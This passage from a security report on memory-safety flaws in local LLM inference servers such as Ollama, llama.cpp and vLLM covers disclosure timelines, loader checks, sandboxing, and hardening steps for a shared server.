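| 26 April | Cyera turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign numbers |
| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482, according to Cyera |
| 4 May | Echo publishes the CVE record |
| 26 June | CERT/CC publishes the record for CVE-2026-5757 |

The sources disagree on several dates. Cyera says the record was published on 1 May, but the CVE Program's copy is timestamped 4 May. That copy also shows that Echo reserved the number on 30 April, two days after Cyera was told of the assignment. The timestamps are better evidence of when the record became public, though Echo may well have promised the number earlier. Cyera's timeline also lists a message sent on 29 February, a date that did not exist in 2026. The timeline dates Cyera's research post to 2 May, but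 Cyera's advisory is dated 5 May.

Ollama's developers took 22 days to write a fix, which is reasonable. Most of the delay came afterwards. Ollama asked Cyera to obtain the CVE number, and Cyera waited eight weeks for MITRE to assign one, without success. Echo assigned a number within two days of being asked.

Almost two months after Ollama released version 0.17.1, CERT/CC stated that no patch existed. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama, although Ollama was corresponding with Cyera in the month CERT/CC sent its notice. If the two reports describe the same flaw, a short reply from Ollama could have prevented the mistake.

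### What silent fixes and late records do to users

Many organisations learn about flaws from scanners. The fix for the Ollama flaw came out with no CVE record for scanners to match, and the release notes did not mention security. The security company Mondoo therefore advises against relying on CVE data alone.

Ollama users who installed each new version as it came out were protected from late February, about ten weeks before scanners could warn of the flaw on 4 May. Users who waited for that warning had about a day to upgrade before a public exploit program was available on 5 May.

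The Go project's vulnerability database took even longer to list the flaw. OSV's copy dates the entry to 27 July, five months after the fix. Developers who checked their Go programs only against that database would have missed the flaw until then.

Fixing a flaw quietly can give users time to update before attackers know where to look, but this is less effective when the code is public, as Ollama's is. The commit message mentioned a new check on tensor sizes during quantization. An attacker could have worked out the flaw from the changes, while most operators don't read commits. Cyera warned Ollama about this risk on 26 February. A quiet fix also works best when updates install automatically, which they don't on Linux, where many shared servers run.

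NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, describes two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249, neither of which is a memory error. The updater did not verify the signature on a download, and an attacker who controlled the update server's reply could place a program where Windows would run it at login. The advice at the time was to turn automatic updates off, which left Windows users to install other security fixes by hand. Mondoo reported that the developers had added a fix to the source code on 11 May but had not yet released it. Current releases should contain the fix. NewMaxx mentions no attacks.

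A vulnerability record that lists no fixed version, like the one for CVE-2026-5757, can cause a scanner to raise false alarms. After enough of them, people may start to ignore the scanner.

Version ranges can make a vulnerable build look safe or a safe build look vulnerable. CVE Program's *llama.cpp b5702–b7653 Out-of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure* (2026) lists b7653 as the last build affected by CVE-2026-43630. OSV's *llama.cpp b4882-b8487 Out-of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure*, generated from the same record at a different time, lists every build from b4882 up to b8487, so build b8000 is vulnerable according to OSV but not the CVE Program. Linux distributions have to determine whether their own packages are affected, and in August Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) still marked the llama.cpp package in release 26.04 as needing evaluation.

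### Reports that llama.cpp closed without a fix

Cyera had more trouble with llama.cpp than with Ollama. It reported the batch overflow, CVE-2026-43627, on 13 July 2025. The project closed that report without a fix in January 2026, and around May it closed a report about the idle-model flaw the same way. MITRE again assigned no CVE numbers, despite months of follow-up. VulnCheck reserved them in May 2026 and published the records on 6 August, almost 13 months after the first report.

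This is Cyera's account, and it omits the maintainers' reasons in most cases. It also omits how many reports they receive and how many people handle them. Some closures are easier to defend than others.

The Android reports arrived on 7 January 2026, three weeks after the project had replaced the code in b7446. The maintainers closed them the same day because they saw nothing left to fix in the old sample. But dozens of projects had copied that sample, and their developers needed to know that the copies were dangerous. Cyera also considers the replacement only partly safe, because its C++ code still doesn't stop one thread from releasing memory that another is using.

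Either llama.cpp or the program that calls it could check for the values that cause the batch overflow. According to the CVE Program's *llama.cpp b1283–b9058 Integer Overflow in llama_batch_init() Function* (2026), an attacker passes bad sizes to a function in the library. The calling program normally chooses those sizes, and C libraries often leave such checks to the caller. Cyera advises developers to validate the values before calling the function. Still, a check in the library would protect every program that uses it. An overflow can occur when the code on each side leaves the check to the other, as happened with Ollama's `strcpy` overflow.

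Leaving the idle-model flaw open is harder to justify, since any client that can reach the server may be able to trigger it, although only if the server runs with a particular option. GitHub has automatically closed other llama.cpp reports for inactivity, so perhaps nobody decided to reject this one.

llama.cpp's maintainers have responded quickly to other reports, including the one from Databricks in 2024, which they dealt with in six days. Their security policy explains why they gave flaws in the RPC server less attention, but it doesn't settle what should happen to reports about the ordinary web server, whose whole purpose is to accept requests from other programs.

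## Which defences stop which flaws

A loader that checked every declared size against the data it had would have stopped the Ollama leak and most of llama.cpp's parser flaws. It would not have stopped an overflow in a video decoder or a server freeing a cache block too early. Those flaws need other defences, and for some flaws the only good defence is to fix the code.

### A safe loader

The checks from earlier sections fit into a short routine:

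```
reject if tensor_count > 100,000

for each tensor in the header:
    reject if it has more than 4 dimensions or an unknown number type
    reject if the first dimension is not a multiple of block_size
    elements = 1
    for each dimension d:
        elements = checked_multiply(elements, d)
    size = checked_multiply(elements / block_size, bytes_per_block)
    reject if offset > data_length
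    reject if size > data_length - offset

for each quantized layer:
    reject if the scales or zero points do not match the number of groups
    reject if any group index < 0 or >= number of groups
```

`data_length` is the number of bytes that actually follow the header, and `checked_multiply` rejects the file if the product overflows its number type. The limit of 100,000 is an example.

The size comparison works only if the multiplication before it is checked for overflow. pjdurden gives the example of a tensor of 2^33 by 2^33 numbers. The product of the dimensions is 2^66, which wraps to 0 in 64 bits, so the tensor appears to need zero bytes and passes the comparison for any file. The comparison itself is safe because it subtracts instead of adding, and does so only after the offset has passed its own check.

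A program has to check an input's declared size before it reserves memory. vLLM now does this for embeddings that clients supply. A sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that would fill hundreds of gigabytes, so the server calculates the full size first and refuses anything above 2 GiB, according to vLLM's *Security*. The limit prevents the server from running out of memory, but it doesn't check the indices inside the tensor, and invalid indices caused the out-of-bounds write in CVE-2025-62164.

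A safe loader also can't protect later arithmetic. In CVE-2026-27940, llama.cpp's parser added the size of its own records to a valid total without checking for overflow. Any code that calculates with the loader's numbers needs checked arithmetic too.

These checks should take negligible time compared with reading several gigabytes from disk. The more serious objection is that strict rules can reject old models that work, as ONNX Runtime's developers found.

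### What Go, Rust and checked C++ prevent

C++ programmers can get bounds checks by using containers that compare each index with their length.

| Error | Go | Rust | C++ with bounds checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | Stops the program | Stops the program | Stops the program, but only in checked containers |
| Use-after-free | Automatic memory management prevents it | The compiler rejects it | Still possible |
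| Uninitialized read | New memory contains zeros | The compiler rejects it | Still possible |
| Integer overflow | Wraps | Wraps in release builds by default | Wraps, or has no defined result |
| Excessive memory request | Can crash the program | Can crash the program | Can crash the program |

The Go and Rust columns apply only to code that uses no `unsafe` features and doesn't call C or GPU routines. Even in such Go code, two threads that change the same slice without a lock can corrupt memory.

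Crashes remain a problem in every column, though a crash is much less harmful than a leak of other people's prompts. According to VulnCheck's *Ollama Remote Denial of Service via Attacker-Controlled Allocation in GGUF Metadata Parser* (2026), a file of less than one kilobyte can trigger CVE-2026-65315, the crash in Ollama's Go parser that still has no listed fix. As of 22 July 2026, CISA had recorded no exploitation of it. An older flaw let a model file cause a division by zero in Ollama's Go code. OSV's *CVE-2025-0317* (2025) lists versions up to 0.3.14 as affected and mentions no attacks.

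Adding checked containers to an existing C++ engine takes less work than rewriting it. They would have stopped Gerste's attack on Ollama's mllama code, which wrote beyond the end of a standard C++ list, but not the `strcpy` overflows, which involved no container, or the use-after-free in llama.cpp's idle-model option. Cyera notes that llama.cpp's core frees memory by hand and that several of the interfaces it audited lacked proper locks. Safe Rust would not compile code in which one thread frees an object that another still uses, and Go would keep the object until both had finished.

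None of the three languages would notice the KV cache errors that KVGuard detects, because every access stays inside the buffer.

### Parsing and quantizing in a separate process

Chrome's developers assume that some memory errors will remain in the code. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the browser's "rule of 2" to model code, as to any other memory-unsafe code. The rule lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A C++ parser for untrustworthy models already combines the first two, so it has to run in a sandbox.

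A model server could follow this rule when a client uploads a file:

1. The main server starts a fresh worker program with an empty environment and no network access, and gives it the uploaded file.
2. The worker parses and quantizes the model and writes the result to one output file.
3. The worker exits, and the main server checks the output as it would check a stranger's file.

The worker has to start as a new program because a process forked from the main server on Linux begins with a copy of the server's memory, including any prompts. It should also handle only one job, or one user's private model could leak into the next user's model.

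With this arrangement, the Ollama over-read would have exposed little besides the attacker's own file. The attacker could still have pushed the result to another machine, but it would not have contained anyone's prompts or keys.

llamafile already has a sandbox for its whole server. According to its *Security* page, the server on Linux gives up the right to open outgoing connections, write files or start programs once it has loaded. It can still read any file that its user account can read, unless the operator adds the `--confine-reads` option. That option limits it to a few folders, mainly the ones that hold the model's files.

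A ban on outgoing connections stops a compromised server from contacting a machine of the attacker's choice, but the server can still send stolen data in its reply to a connection the attacker opened. The ban therefore only partly prevents an attacker from sending data out, which is the reason the page gives for calling it the most valuable restriction.

The sandbox has a larger gap, because llamafile skips it whenever it uses a GPU. Graphics drivers need access that the sandbox would block. The page describes this as the common case in production. On macOS and Windows the sandbox doesn't work, so llamafile logs a notice and runs without it.

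### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker out. gVisor puts its own substitute kernel in between and handles most of a program's requests there. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a full kernel of its own. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* compares the two as the company offers them:

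| | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Under 0.2 seconds | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Fixed overhead | Low; varies with use | A quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB |
| GPU support | Selected models | None |

The overhead is tiny compared with a language model, but the last row rules out Google's microVMs for most large models. An operator can instead assign a whole GPU to an ordinary virtual machine, though other machines then can't use it.

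gVisor supports GPUs by passing a program's commands on to NVIDIA's driver on the host. It allows only commands on a list and doesn't otherwise examine most of what they do. gVisor's *GPU Support* therefore warns that a flaw in a permitted driver function remains open to attack from inside the sandbox, and that operators have to keep the driver up to date. The project calls the effect on GPU speed negligible but gives no measurements.

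The software that connects containers to GPUs can have flaws too. In 2024 Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let attackers escape from containers. NVIDIA fixed it that September, and no attacks using it are publicly known. NVIDIA has since fixed other flaws in the toolkit, so operators need a current release.

All these barriers protect the host and its other programs. They do little to protect users' prompts, because an out-of-bounds read in the server can expose them without leaving the container. Running an old Ollama version in a virtual machine still leaves users' conversations open to the quantization flaw.

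### Separate servers for separate groups

The operator has to run a separate server process for each group to keep one group's prompts away from another. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* makes the operator responsible for this and also recommends separate networks.

The main drawback of running a separate server for each department is memory use. If four departments each load a copy of a 5.6-gigabyte model, the copies take up 22.4 gigabytes, not counting KV caches. Several servers can take turns on one GPU, but Google Cloud advises against this for sandboxed programs because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. Clearing the KV cache between users uses far fewer resources, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, but it leaves copies of the text in ordinary memory.

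vLLM's cache salts are a lighter measure for one shared server. vLLM recommends a random value of 256 bits for each user or group, since an attacker who guesses the salt can time that group's prompts again. Salts reduce the reuse of cached text, and they don't prevent bookkeeping errors in the KV cache.

In vLLM, a client can label a picture with an identifier so that the server recognises it later. A second client who sends the same identifier gets output based on the first client's picture. The salt separates the two clients' entries in the prefix cache, but vLLM also has two caches for processed media, and it advises using random identifiers.

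### Logins, proxies and secrets

The developers of model servers mostly expect somebody else to handle access.

| Server | Login | Developers' main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | None on the local interface | Update regularly, secure access, watch for unusual activity |
| llama.cpp | Optional API key | Keep the server off untrusted networks; run unknown models in a sandbox |
| vLLM | Optional API key for some functions | Use a proxy that passes on only chosen functions |
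| NVIDIA Triton | Optional shared secret for chosen functions | Use a gateway; don't allow changes to models |
| OpenVINO Model Server | None | Use a proxy, or listen only on the local machine |

Ollama's *Security* has only three short lines on access control, which is too little for a program that so many people put on a network. *Security Considerations*, for Intel's OpenVINO model server, states just as clearly that the server has no access control, but it also tells operators what to put in front of it.

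vLLM's API key protects less than its name suggests. It covers addresses that begin with `/v1` and a few similar prefixes. Without the key, a client can still run the model through `/invocations`, and on some servers it can pause the engine or change the model's weights. vLLM's developers therefore tell operators not to rely on the key alone. A proxy should list the functions that users need and block all others, because a list of forbidden functions goes out of date whenever a new release adds one.

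Triton has a safer default for models, loading them at startup and refusing later changes unless the operator changes a setting. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* recommends turning off functions that a service doesn't need. Restricting the shared-memory interface would have blocked Wiz's attack on the Python backend. The container image includes an account with limited rights, and running Triton under that account prevents an attacker who takes over the server from immediately becoming root.

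Passwords and keys are safest on another machine. vLLM suggests supplying them through a file or a secrets manager instead of environment variables. This keeps them out of the environment that the server receives at startup, but a key that the server reads from a file stays in its memory. If a server needs a registry token only to download models, a separate machine can download them without giving the server the token. When vLLM runs across several machines with the Ray framework, it copies nearly all environment variables to every worker unless the operator lists exceptions.

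Updating doesn't help if the developers haven't fixed the flaw. vLLM's developers decided not to fix a flaw in how their old engine communicates between machines, because the fix would have been too invasive. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2017* repeats their advice to use a secure network. The newer engine doesn't have the flaw. llama.cpp's policy covers the web server but excludes bugs that only let an attacker make it unavailable, so bugs that only crash it may never get an advisory.

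### Signatures, safetensors and scanners

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one somebody published. A digital signature also shows who published it, because the publisher signs the hash with a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Neither check tests whether the tensor sizes are valid, so a malformed file can pass both. The malicious file in the Ollama attack, for example, passed its SHA-256 check.

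A hash recorded earlier can reveal that a file has since changed. Someone who had recorded the hash of a Mir2k model before 26 November would have noticed that the file with the malicious template was different. llama.cpp's developers recommend comparing every download with a known good hash. Chromium's developers go further and consider a model of verified origin as safe as the browser's own code, which is reasonable for models that Google builds and delivers itself. For a stranger's upload on a public hub, a signature would prove only that the same stranger made it.

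The safetensors format rules out pickle's kind of attack, and its standard loader checks that each tensor's shape, number type and position agree. This covers most of the pseudocode above, but not the last part, because the loader has no information about which tensors hold positions in other tensors. A safetensors file can therefore carry the group index of 9 that makes a GPTQ kernel access memory out of bounds.

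Model scanners mostly look for code. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a warning about malicious chat templates in GGUF files, and the company's *PAIT LMAFL 300* covers unusual code blocks in llamafiles. A clean result for either doesn't show that the file's tensor sizes are safe. Llamafiles deserve extra caution because they are programs, and whoever builds one can leave out the sandbox.

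llama.cpp's policy states that there are "no reliable methods to detect malicious models". That is right about a model trained to behave badly, but too pessimistic about malformed files, since a false size is a matter of arithmetic. A scanner could run the loader checks before the file reaches a server. It would then be parsing hostile files itself and would need the same protection.

### The defences compared

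This table covers defences that developers build into the program. "Isolated process" means the faulty code runs in a process without secrets or outgoing connections.

| Flaw | Loader checks | Memory-safe language | Isolated process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared size larger than the data | Stops: the comparison fails | Limits: `unsafe` and C code skip the checks | Limits: the read finds only that process's memory |
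| Integer overflow in a parser | Stops: checked arithmetic reports it | Limits: the bad access becomes a crash | Limits: the attacker's code finds no secrets |
| Excessive memory request | Stops: the size exceeds the file | No effect: the program still crashes | Limits: only the worker crashes |
| Bad group index | Stops: the index is out of range | No effect: the GPU kernel is separate code | No effect: the engine needs the prompts |
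| Address supplied by an RPC client | No effect: there is no file | No effect: using a raw address takes `unsafe` code | Limits: the attacker controls one process |
| Overflow in a video decoder | No effect: the video comes with a request | Stops, if the decoder is written in it | Limits: the attacker controls only the decoder |
| Use-after-free between threads | No effect: the file is valid | Stops, in safe code | Limits: the attacker stays in one process |
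| Cache block freed too early | No effect: the file is valid | No effect: the block number is valid | No effect: users share the process |

Operators can add these defences without changing the program:

| Flaw | Login, and no model creation for users | Outgoing-traffic rules | One server per group | Signed files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared size larger than the data | Limits: only administrators can add files | Limits: the leak stays on the server | Limits: memory holds one group's prompts | Limits: keeps out strangers' files |
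| Integer overflow in a parser | Limits: as above | Limits: the attacker's code can't call out | Limits: one group is at risk | Limits: as above |
| Excessive memory request | Limits: as above | No effect: a crash sends nothing | Limits: other groups keep working | Limits: as above |
| Bad group index | Limits: as above | No effect: the damage is in the answers | Limits: one group is at risk | Limits: as above |
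| Address supplied by an RPC client | No effect: the RPC server has no login, so it needs a firewall | Limits: the attacker's code can't call out | Limits: one group is at risk | No effect: there is no file |
| Overflow in a video decoder | Limits: users can still send videos | Limits: as above | Limits: one group is at risk | No effect: videos come from users |
| Use-after-free between threads | Limits: users can still send requests | Limits: as above | Limits: one group is at risk | No effect: the file is valid |
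| Cache block freed too early | No effect: normal requests cause it | No effect: the data leaves in an answer | Limits: mix-ups stay in the group | No effect: the file is valid |

No entry in the second table reads "stops". An operator can reduce the number of possible attackers and how much they can steal, but only a code change removes a flaw.

### An Ollama server shared by 40 people

Suppose a company runs Ollama 0.17.0 on a Linux server in its office. Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 so that 40 staff can use it, and the router forwards no traffic from the internet. Four kinds of attacker could exploit the quantization flaw, CVE-2026-7482: an unknown device on the network, a member of staff, a web page open in a staff member's browser, and someone with an ordinary account on the server.

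NewMaxx recommends restricting access before upgrading, because the upgrade doesn't add a login. In that order, the list of attackers who can still steal memory shrinks like this:

| After this measure | Strange device | Member of staff | Web page | Account on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firewall admits only the staff network | Only from that network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
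| Local listening and a proxy with a login | Only with a stolen password | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proxy blocks model creation and push | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outgoing-traffic rules | No | No | No | Yes |
| Upgrade | No | No | No | No |

The firewall rule blocks the guest Wi-Fi. As the hosting company centron points out, it doesn't distinguish between clients on the same subnet, so malware on any of the 40 laptops can still connect. A web page that uses DNS rebinding can also connect, because its requests come from a staff computer.

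To require a login, the company sets Ollama back to 127.0.0.1 and puts a proxy such as nginx in front of it. Copying the example in Ollama's FAQ isn't enough, because it forwards every request without a password or encryption. Like the tunnel commands, it also gets requests past Ollama's check for local names. With a login, an attack from a web page fails because the browser doesn't send the password to the attacker's site. A dishonest employee can still carry out the whole attack. Each person needs a separate password so that the logs show who did what.

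**Blocking functions.** Staff need to chat and list models. The proxy can block uploads and requests to create, push, download, copy or delete models, leaving those tasks to an administrator, who then has to install models on request. Blocking these requests also stops staff from crashing the server for everyone through CVE-2026-65315, which an upgrade might not fix. People with an account on the machine can bypass the proxy by connecting to 127.0.0.1 directly.

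The server's outgoing traffic may now go only to the registries that the company uses, as trackr.live advises, so an attacker who gets past the proxy can no longer send leaked memory straight to an outside machine. Scanning outgoing traffic for passwords would be a poor substitute, because the memory leaks as 32-bit numbers rather than readable text. The rule doesn't stop someone with an account on the server, who can run a registry on the same machine and push the model there.

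Upgrading to version 0.17.1 stops all four attackers from exploiting the flaw, and version 0.35.0 also fixes the path traversal flaw that attackers have reportedly used. The administrator should check that the server has restarted, since the old process can keep running after the new version is installed. Upgrading takes minutes, so there is little reason to leave it until last. The earlier measures are still worth having because they will also reduce the harm from the next flaw.

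The company should now remove unneeded secrets from Ollama's environment and replace every key that was there. Replacing them before the upgrade could have exposed the new ones as well. Keys for Ollama's cloud service don't expire, according to Ollama, so a stolen one works until someone revokes it. The company can also search its logs for pushes to unknown registries, but it can't take back prompts that have already leaked.
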